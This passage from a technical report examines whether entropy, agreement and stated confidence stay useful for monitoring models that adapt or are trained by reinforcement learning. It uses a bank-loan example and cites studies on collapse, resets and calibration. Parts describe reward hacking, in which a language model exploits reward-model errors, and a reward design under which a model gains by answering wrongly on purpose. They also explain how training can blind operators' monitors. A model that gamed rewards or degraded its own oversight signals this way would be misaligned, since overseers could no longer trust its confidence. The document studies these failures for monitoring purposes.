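Changing z to −z swaps the two probabilities, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), and the swap does not change the entropy. Suppose two versions of a model are almost certain about every applicant but give opposite answers for one group. Both have an entropy close to zero, so the objective does not favor either. Within the group, each version is right exactly where the other is wrong, so their error rates differ unless each gets half the group right. This is also true of groups whose members all have the same true label, which Shamsi and colleagues mistakenly treat as an exception, since one version could be right about everyone and the other about no one. With more than two classes, any reshuffling of the probabilities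 among the classes leaves the entropy unchanged.

They also demonstrated the problem using DeYO, a method that minimizes entropy only on inputs that pass a reliability filter. They ran it five times on zoom-blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, 34.6%.

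### Collapse

The gradient above is computed as if each logit could change independently. But a network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so an update based on some inputs also changes the outputs for others. Suppose adaptation replaces each logit z with γz + b. If b = 0, raising γ works like lowering the temperature in temperature scaling, so entropy falls but the predicted labels stay the same.

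Changing the shift b can change the predicted labels. Suppose 70% of applicants have a logit of −1.5 and repay, and the other 30% have a logit of 1.5 and default. All predictions are right at first. Lowering entropy pushes b down for the first group and up for the second. Because the first group is larger, b falls far enough that the model predicts everyone will repay.

| Shift b | Average entropy (nats) | Predicted to default | Error rate |
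|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 30% | 0% |
| −1 | 0.39 | 30% | 0% |
| −2 | 0.29 | 0% | 30% |
| −3 | 0.18 | 0% | 30% |
| −5 | 0.05 | 0% | 30% |

A model that updates itself by lowering its own entropy can collapse, assigning nearly all inputs to one or a few classes. Wang and colleagues point out that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution: giving the most likely class a probability of one. They try to prevent this by optimizing whole batches with shared parameters, but a batch also has a trivial solution, since the model can give every input the same answer.

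Shared parameters also explain how entropy steps can correct mistakes. If the model gives an applicant who will repay a logit of 0.4, it wrongly predicts default, and a shift of −1 corrects the prediction. In the example, the shift then continues until the model predicts that every defaulter will repay.

Entropy falls both while the model improves and while it gets worse, so an operator cannot tell from its direction which is happening. *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) tracked Tent on photographs with artificial snow. Uncertainty dropped quickly, while accuracy rose briefly and then fell until the model collapsed. A monitor that checks only for rising entropy would have missed the collapse.

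### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Lowering entropy does more than reinforce answers that were already right, because Tent can improve accuracy even when it has no such answers to learn from. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) took a set of noisy ImageNet photographs, removed the 45% that the original model classified correctly, and let Tent adapt to the rest. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when Tent used all the images. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose correct label was among the model's top ten guesses.

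Press and colleagues attribute the initial gain in accuracy to changes in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent images inside the network. Lowering entropy pulls the embeddings of similar images into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to the average embeddings of the training classes, so the final layer still labels the images correctly. Later the clusters drift away from those averages, and accuracy falls.

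Both effects were measured over 50,000 steps on three collections of distorted photographs. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. While accuracy was rising, larger gains tended to accompany greater tightening, with a correlation of 0.70. While it was falling, the clusters moved farther from the training averages, and the increase in distance had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy.

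The number of steps before accuracy peaks depends on the data, so a fixed limit on updates will often be wrong. The distance from new clusters to the average training embedding of each class would be a better guide, but methods such as Tent assume that the operator no longer has the training data. A bank usually does have it, and could store these averages before deployment. Matching new clusters to them would be harder for loan applicants than for photographs if defaulters and repayers do not form distinct clusters.

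### Resetting the model

Collapse may take a long time to appear. In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023), Lee, Das and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of distortion in sequence. After one pass the error rate was 12.6%, better than the original model's 18.3%, but after 50 passes without a reset it was 45.8%.

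The simplest protection is to restore the original parameters at regular intervals. RDumb (2023) does this every 1,000 steps. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared RDumb with their own method, which resets only when collapse seems near. They used long streams of ImageNet photographs in which one distortion gradually gives way to another, at three levels of difficulty.

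They added each kind of reset to two methods. ETA minimizes entropy on selected low-entropy inputs and has no protection against collapse. ROID repeatedly blends the adapted parameters with the original ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, periodic resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
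| ETA, adaptive resets | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Periodic resets rescued ETA but slightly reduced ROID's accuracy on the easier streams, where each reset erased useful adaptation that the model had to relearn. How well a fixed interval works also depends on how fast the data change. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied how long each distortion lasted on a hard stream, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%.

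To decide when to reset, their method averages the raw scores over a batch, applies the softmax and computes

C = Σₖ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ

where p̂ₖ is the resulting probability of class k. C is the negative of an entropy, so it rises when the model's predictions concentrate on fewer classes. If C exceeds its own running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and the further C is above the average, the more layers it resets. Resetting every layer instead reduced ROID's accuracy on a hard stream from 21.4% to 16.0%.

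C can reveal a problem that average predictive entropy hides. In the bank example, average entropy falls as the shift grows, but the predictions also become more alike, and C measures this concentration. On a hard stream, Lim and colleagues found a correlation of magnitude 0.88 between C and accuracy. However, C also rises when the inputs come mostly from one class, and without labels an operator can't distinguish this from collapse. Lim and colleagues argue that unnecessary resets do little harm, and in one test more resets improved accuracy. False alarms do more harm if each one sends a bank employee to investigate.

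A reset, like retraining, changes the model's normal level of entropy. If resets are periodic, a monitor could compare the entropy 500 steps after one reset with the entropy 500 steps after earlier resets. It can't make this comparison with adaptive resets, because the intervals vary and some layers keep their adapted parameters.

### Comparing the adapted model with the original

An adapted model's confidence may still be informative when compared with the original model's. After 50 passes of Tent, Lee and colleagues took the label that the original model had predicted for each image and calculated

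adapted model's probability for that label − original model's probability for that label

This difference separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 89.4%. The adapted model's own confidence managed only 58.3%, not far above guessing.

They attribute this to the influence of other inputs. On its own, each image's entropy step would raise the probability of its predicted label, but all the images share parameters. Gradients from correctly classified images of a class tend to point in similar directions and reinforce each other. Gradients from images wrongly assigned to the class are less aligned with these, so the combined update often lowers the probability of the wrong label. As adaptation continued, the originally predicted label lost probability on more and more images, and a growing share of those predictions were wrong.

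In the bank example, a shift of −3 raises the probability of repayment from 0.82 to 0.99 for applicants who repay. For defaulters, the probability of default, which was the original prediction, falls from 0.82 to 0.18. The original label has therefore lost probability for 30% of applicants, the same as the error rate, even though average entropy has fallen by more than half. But checking for lost probability would miss the applicant whose logit moved from −0.4 to −3, because the original label was wrong and gained probability.

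Press and colleagues also use changes in a model's labels to estimate how accurate the original model was on new data. They adapt the model to a dataset and count how many of 1,000 images receive a different label, giving more weight to images on which the original model was confident. They convert this weighted count into an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted to labelled datasets. Over 23 datasets, the average error was 5.75 percentage points, about 30% lower than the next best method's. The estimate is for the original model, so it does not show whether the adapted model is better or worse.

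A change from the original label can also mean that adaptation has worked. On CIFAR-10, the original model was right about 82% of the time, so most of its labels were worth keeping. On the hard streams that Lim and colleagues used, it was right only 1.3% of the time, while ROID with adaptive resets was right 22.2% of the time. Nearly all of the adapted model's correct answers must therefore have differed from the original model's. An operator needs to know roughly how accurate the original model is on the new data before treating a loss of confidence as a warning.

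### Filtering by entropy

Many methods try to prevent collapse by skipping inputs with high entropy, on which the model is more often wrong. DeYO also cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and checks how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If it hardly falls, the model may be relying on something other than the object's shape, so DeYO skips the image.

Filtering often improves accuracy. When Shamsi and colleagues adapted a Vision Transformer to heavily distorted photographs one image at a time, accuracy averaged 51.6% over the distortions with Tent and 60.6% with DeYO. But an entropy filter depends on the same quantity that the updates lower. Suppose the bank updates its model only on applicants with an entropy below 0.28 nats. The applicant with a logit of −0.4 has an entropy of 0.67 and is excluded. If updates from other applicants move that logit to −3, the entropy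 falls to 0.19, so the applicant passes the filter and the model trains on its own wrong prediction.

This protection can fail. ETA uses an entropy filter and still fell to 0.3% accuracy on the hard streams. Zhang and colleagues filtered out the highest-entropy images before adapting Tent, but Tent still became overconfident and collapsed. Lee and colleagues found that fixed thresholds let through most images, including many that the model misclassified. Filtering by entropy can protect accuracy for a while, but it does not preserve entropy as a signal of drift, because each update on an accepted input still lowers entropy.

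Lee and colleagues instead updated the model only on images for which the label it originally predicted had not lost probability. After 50 passes on CIFAR-10, this reduced Tent's error rate from 45.8% to 14.1%. When the stream also included images from unknown classes, it reduced the error rate on the known classes from 85.2% to 15.8%. Their method also penalizes predictions that concentrate on a few classes, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

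### Conservative entropy minimization

COME, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives the model a way to remain uncertain. For K classes with raw scores f₁ to f_K, it defines an uncertainty mass

u = K / Σₖ exp(fₖ)

and gives the rest of the mass to the classes. It then minimizes the entropy of the class masses and u together, so one way to lower this entropy is to put more mass on u. COME also removes the part of each input's gradient that would lengthen its vector of raw scores.

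Suppose the misclassified applicant's scores are −0.2 for default and 0.2 for repayment, so the logit is −0.4. No other score vector of the same length has a larger gap between its two scores. If the length stays fixed, the probability of repayment can't rise above 0.60 and the entropy can't fall below 0.67. The answer stays wrong but still looks uncertain. However, the parameters are shared, so updates on other inputs can lengthen the vector.

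Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's confidence:

maximum class probability ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−K/(u₀ − δ)))

Here u₀ is the original model's uncertainty mass, which is at most 1, and δ is the largest change allowed. With two classes and u₀ − δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.98. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the exponential is at most e^(−1000), so the bound is practically 1 and places no useful limit on confidence. The evidence for COME on ImageNet is therefore experimental.

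The next table gives their results for a Vision Transformer on heavily distorted ImageNet photographs. "Separate" means the model starts afresh for each distortion, and "continuous" means it adapts to all 15 in sequence without a reset. The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that an operator would flag using a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy, separate | False positives, separate | Accuracy, continuous | False positives, continuous |
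|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.8% | 67.5% | 39.8% | 68.4% |
| Tent | 52.8% | 70.1% | 59.8% | 71.8% |
| Tent with COME | 61.2% | 66.5% | 63.2% | 67.1% |

Tent made the model more accurate but worse at ranking its answers by their risk of error. COME improved accuracy further and made the ranking slightly better than the original model's. COME had a much larger effect on SAR, which combines an entropy filter with updates that favour stable parameter settings. In the continuous test, SAR collapsed and averaged 30.4% accuracy, while SAR with COME averaged 65.1%.

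Lim and colleagues got very different results on their longer streams, where they used an older network, ResNet-50. Adding COME to ETA reduced accuracy from 43.2% to 6.3% on the easy streams. Adding it to ROID reduced accuracy to 0.1% at every level, the same as random guessing. With EATA, which is ETA plus a penalty for moving important parameters away from their original values, COME reduced accuracy much less, from 49.5% to 46.7% on the easy streams. On a smaller dataset of images in unfamiliar styles, it raised EATA's accuracy from 41.6% to 45.1%.

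COME can therefore protect both accuracy and the ranking of errors on short streams, but a model meant to adapt for months would still need another safeguard against collapse. Even in the successful tests, catching 95% of errors meant flagging about two thirds of the right answers. These false-positive rates also measure only how well uncertainty ranks errors above right answers, not whether average uncertainty rises with the error rate.

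### Confidence over a region

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Entropy*, attribute some failures to inconsistent predictions for similar inputs. They tested entropy minimization on a balanced stream and on one whose mix of classes was uneven and kept changing. Entropy fell to a similar level in both, but predictions for an image and its neighbours in feature space diverged much more on the uneven stream. Adapting on low-entropy images whose predictions were inconsistent with those of their neighbours still caused a collapse. Adapting only on the consistent low-entropy images worked about as well as using both groups.

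Their method, ReCAP, replaces the entropy of one input x with an average over a region of nearby points x̃:

average entropy at x̃ + λ × average divergence between the predictions at x and x̃

The first term rewards confidence across the region, and the second penalizes inconsistent predictions. Sampling many nearby points would take too long, so Hu and colleagues model the region as a Gaussian distribution and minimize upper bounds that they can compute directly. Their method took 116 seconds to adapt to 50,000 images, compared with 110 for Tent.

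When a ResNet-50 adapted to one distorted photograph at a time, accuracy was 30.6% without adaptation, 21.5% with Tent, 44.1% with DeYO and 46.4% with ReCAP. Combining ReCAP with DeYO's filter raised it to 48.9%. These gains support using region-level confidence to protect accuracy, but Hu and colleagues' main experiments do not test whether confidence matches the error rate. ReCAP still lowers entropy, and also lowers the disagreement between predictions for neighbouring inputs. That disagreement might otherwise have served as a second signal, but once a model has been trained to reduce it, an operator can't assume that a low value means a low error rate.

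### Adapting several copies

Shamsi and colleagues adapt three copies of a model's normalization parameters and combine the resulting predictions. On the zoom-blurred photographs where DeYO's accuracy varied so much between seeds, this raised average accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%. Adding a term that rewards differences among the copies' predictions raised it to 54.8%. Using three copies roughly triples the computation needed to make predictions.

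The bank could also measure how much the copies disagree, but Shamsi and colleagues evaluate only accuracy. They found that without the extra term, the copies tended to follow similar paths, as one would expect from models with the same starting point and objective. When the copies are trained with the term, their disagreement depends partly on the weight the developer gives it. The bank would have to check on labelled data from past shifts whether that disagreement rises with the error rate.

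## What happens when language models are trained on confidence or against disagreement?

Language models give an operator more uncertainty signals than classifiers do. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The operator can average the entropy over an answer's tokens, sample many answers to one question and measure how often they agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Training can suppress these signals or move them in opposite directions.

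Developers usually train a model on large amounts of text first and then improve it with reinforcement learning. If a program can check the answers, the model samples several answers to a question, and the program gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An update then makes the better answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, weights each answer by its advantage:

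A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

The average and standard deviation cover the answers to that one question.

### Rewards for right answers

Suppose an update changes the raw score of each possible answer by η times its advantage. For small η, the entropy changes by about

−η · Cov(log p, A)

where p is an answer's probability. Entropy therefore falls when the answers that the model already favors earn the higher rewards. Take a question with two possible answers, and leave out the division by the standard deviation for simplicity. If the right answer has a probability of 0.7, the advantages are 0.3 and −0.7, the covariance is 0.18, and entropy falls. If the right answer has a probability of only 0.3, the covariance is −0.18, and entropy rises until both answers are equally likely.

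Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived this kind of relation and found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. They tested eleven models, and a 2025 blog summary of their paper reports that entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. Those steps also brought 76% of the total gain in performance. For runs in which nothing props up the entropy H, they fitted the score R with

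R = −a e^H + b

At zero entropy the score is b − a, so improvement stops when the entropy runs out.

Some of this fall reflects real learning. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes it to the suppression of wrong reasoning paths. But the reward also lowers entropy where the model can't tell which answer is right. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. A model that picks A with probability 0.6 is calibrated and is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it picks A with probability q, it is right with probability

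0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1. Training then lowers the error rate from 0.48 to 0.40 but lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to zero.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that every policy that maximizes the expected reward gives a single right response a probability of one. This is too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over several right responses earns just as much, although the reward doesn't favor keeping that spread. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error, counting only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

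Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that GRPO raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. The model's confidence therefore became too high and less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones. An entropy bonus reduced both problems, and an entropy penalty made them worse.

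A model's calibration error can fall during such training even as its stated confidence becomes useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases, the calibration error after training equals the error rate, as it would if the model always claimed full confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 50%, no better than chance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as an earlier source for the observation that reinforcement learning often erodes calibration.

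### Comparing entropy between training runs

The relation between entropy and accuracy depends on how developers run the training, so an operator can't always use Cui and colleagues' formula to infer accuracy from entropy. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its original level. Accuracy on competition problems kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Although all the training data were mathematical, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy across seven benchmarks ranged from −0.89 on programming tasks to 0.63 on following instructions.

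Training settings can also affect entropy. GRPO normally limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. A bank that compares two versions of a language model could mistake the effect of this setting on entropy for a change in reliability.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found no stable relation between entropy and accuracy across several training methods. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a standard test. Another run used Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues had designed to prevent entropy collapse by restricting updates on high-covariance tokens. The run's accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses had grown to the maximum length,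 and the share with a final answer in the required format had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. An operator could have detected this failure without labels or entropy by counting the responses that contained an answer in that format.

### Rewarding the majority

If no program can check the answers, developers can use the model's own uncertainty as the reward, much as Tent does with a classifier. Intuitor rewards self-certainty. For each token, it measures how far the model's distribution π over the vocabulary is from the uniform distribution U, and then averages

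D_KL(U ‖ π) = Σᵥ Uᵥ log(Uᵥ / πᵥ)

over the response. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 earn 0.02 nats, while 0.9 and 0.1 earn 0.51. The true answer does not enter the formula.

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, samples several responses to each question and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens if the majority answer stays the same. Let p be its probability, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best policy then gives the majority answer a probability of

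p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). Real training takes many smaller steps in the same direction.

Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a question give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one. The table applies the formula repeatedly with β = 1. The last column gives the chance that eight sampled responses include at least one that differs from the majority answer.

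| Round | Wrong majority answer | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Dissent among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 | 98% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 83% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 0.41 | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 0.20 | 23% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% | 0.09 | 9% |

At the start, an operator who sampled eight responses would almost certainly notice that the question was disputed and could send it to a human. After four rounds, the operator would usually see eight identical answers. If the 60% majority had been right, the entropy and dissent columns would be the same, but accuracy would have risen from 60% to 99%.

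This also explains why accuracy can rise without labels. If the majority is right on three quarters of such questions, the average accuracy of a single response starts at 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55% and approaches 75%. Dissent approaches zero, although a quarter of the answers are still wrong.

The formula treats each question separately. In a test close to this setting, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time with an entropy-based reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. But training on one problem can also affect others. Training on six problems where the reward mostly went to wrong answers still helped the model solve two problems outside the training set.

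### When accuracy rose and when it fell

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 responses. On two collections of mathematics problems, the model's best accuracy matched that achieved by training with true answers. On the third and harder collection, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training with true answers eventually achieved. It then collapsed, just as agreement with the majority suddenly rose.

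The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens, followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Its token entropy was therefore very high, which could trigger an alarm if entropy were monitored. But a monitor based on agreement across responses would rate the model as certain as it had ever been, so neither measure can replace the other.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a collapsed model that still reasoned sensibly but gave wrong final answers. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then answered 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel after deriving the correct formula. All the responses agreed, so each earned the full reward. Comparing the last line of reasoning with the final answer would have exposed the fault without a label.

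He et al. compared five rewards based on certainty or agreement. Training degraded most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings they found, training with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

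One proposal uses the step at which collapse occurs to compare models without labels before expensive training. However, it defines collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, and reward accuracy compares the model's rewards with the true ones, so an operator without labels could not locate that step.

### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues also trained for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes. With 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while true performance fell. In one test with 32 problems, nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model learned those wrong answers and still improved on other benchmarks.

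Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation that resembles the shared shift b in the earlier classifier example. Suppose each of N problems has two possible answers and a logit

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to one problem and v shifts all of them. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v adds up the signals from all the problems. More problems slow down the separate learning and leave more time for a small shared bias to grow. If every problem starts with the same probability p for its majority answer, and three responses vote, collapse begins at roughly

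N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F)), with F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here δ is the size of the initial shared bias, and F* = 0.096 is the largest value of F. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the critical number is about 660 problems if p = 0.6, and about 17,700 if p = 0.75. Above p = 0.79, a small shared bias shrinks, so the model does not collapse at any size.

In a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. Ding also rewarded the model for spreading its answers evenly over a batch. The model stopped giving every problem the same answer, but it developed a different shared failure and accuracy still fell. An even mix of answers is therefore weak evidence that a model is working well.

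### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a reason for the early gains. Each update combines gradients from many questions, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the errors caused by wrong majority votes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the useful signal adds up.

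They tested this by corrupting true rewards and measuring the cosine between the resulting expected update and the correct one, which equals 1 when the directions match. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% made it slightly negative. The cosine was 0.997 for majority voting and 0.902 for Intuitor. Intuitor favors confident responses on every question, so its errors share a direction.

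The signal still became less accurate. Over 20 steps of majority-vote training, the gap between the majority reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while with true rewards it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. On MATH500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true ones. These were short runs with one model, but errors from successive steps already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

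Shafayat and colleagues found that a labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to choose a good stopping point. Taking the majority labels from a frozen copy of the original model also prevented collapse, with similar accuracy. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model delivered much less of the correct update than labels from the current one. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement across rephrased versions of a question, which kept voting accuracy stable on three models where it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. This makes agreement across rephrasings a training target too, so an operator would need another signal to check it.

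### Penalizing disagreement among reward models

Many tasks, such as writing a polite letter to a loan applicant, have no checkable answer and no meaningful majority answer. For these tasks, developers train a reward model on human preferences and use its scores as rewards. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early paper on using several reward models to reduce this problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or taking the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

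Suppose three reward models score three possible letters. Two of the models overrate letter B because of a mistake they share, and all three overrate letter C because it is long and flattering. Each letter's penalty is half the variance of its three scores.

| Letter | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.3 | 2 |
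| C | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Between A and B, the mean prefers B, while the lowest score and the penalty correctly prefer A. All three methods prefer C to both. More generally, let a reward model's score be the true quality r, plus an error s that all members share, plus an error eₘ of its own. The penalized score is

r + s + average of eₘ − λ · variance of eₘ

Training the language model to maximize this favors answers on which the reward models share large errors and disagree little. The reward models stay frozen, but their disagreement falls because the language model now writes different answers. In the example, the disagreement ends at zero and the score is 5 points too high.

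Experiments support this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, their term for such exploitation, and outperformed single reward models. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained from different random seeds than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some error patterns.

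*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) connects this with a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who trained ensembles of reward models on bootstrapped data. Disagreement among the models was only weakly related to their errors, and using it to choose new examples for labelling worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to all members starting from the same language model, which fits the later finding that a shared checkpoint removes much of an ensemble's disagreement.

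Later work has mainly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* describes versions that share one network and add several output layers or small adapters, and reports that adapters protected better against reward hacking. Another version averages the parameters of several reward models into one. This can make scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but it leaves only one model, so there is no disagreement to monitor.

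### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can instead make the reward depend on whether the model's confidence is right. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

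p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.20 if the model claims full confidence and 0.36 if it states 0.6. A right-or-wrong reward would average 0.60 in both cases.

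If the log loss replaces the Brier score in the reward, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. A calibrated answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct earns an average of 0.60 for correctness minus 0.67 for log loss, or −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. Using the Brier score alone has a similar fault, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns as much as a correct answer given with full confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other bounded proper scoring rules, which reward stating the true probability.

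### Calibration on shifted tasks

The next table compares their method with ordinary training on the multi-paragraph questions. In the "classifier" row, a second language model, trained on labelled answers, predicts whether the first model's answer is right. "Shifted" is the average over six other sets of questions, including school mathematics and trivia.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, shifted | Calibration error, shifted |
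|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. It was still the best method on the shifted tasks, but its calibration error was seven times as high, at 0.21. AUROC hardly changed, from 69% to 68%, so stated confidence still ranked answers about as well, though its level became unreliable. Accuracy differed by only 6 points between the two settings, so with a calibration error that large, an alarm based on average confidence could miss a change of that size.

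A second experiment, with training on mathematics, gave similar results. RLCR's calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. When the model first learned from examples of written uncertainty analysis, these errors fell to 0.08 and 0.18, but accuracy on the other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on the main task. They prove that if a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses tend to be right, an update that improves accuracy conflicts with one that improves calibration. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible end point of training and not the path to it. Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by using separate rewards for the answer and for the tokens that state confidence. The confidence reward partly depends on the share of right answers among several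 responses to the same question, which is less noisy than a single result. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method matched GRPO's accuracy, beat RLCR's by 4.3%, and reduced calibration error from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128.

A confidence reward can only act on values that the model states. A model that nearly always states 0.9 or more will rarely earn a reward for stating 0.3 when 0.3 would be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore trains the model to use a wide range of values before reinforcement learning, which improved calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks.

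All of these rewards must be computed from known correct answers, but one of Damani and colleagues' tests can reveal some overconfidence without them. They sample many responses to a question with only one right answer, average the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and add up the averages. If the model gives 0.8 to one answer and 0.7 to another, the sum is 1.5, which is too high because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The sums for RLCR were close to 1 on the training task but often exceeded 1 on shifted tasks. The test is most useful when the responses disagree, so majority-vote training would disable it by making the model repeat a single answer.

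## Does conformal coverage say whether the model has drifted?

Softmax probabilities, ensemble disagreement and a language model's stated confidence can all be badly calibrated, and an update can make their calibration worse. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to turn any of these signals, even a badly calibrated one, into prediction sets with a chosen coverage, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right label. Even a useless model can reach 90% coverage, so reaching it doesn't show that a model still works well.

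### Split conformal prediction

The bank first divides its labelled loans into a training set and a reference set. It trains the model on the training set alone and freezes it. It then scores each reference loan, here by one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and sorts the n scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

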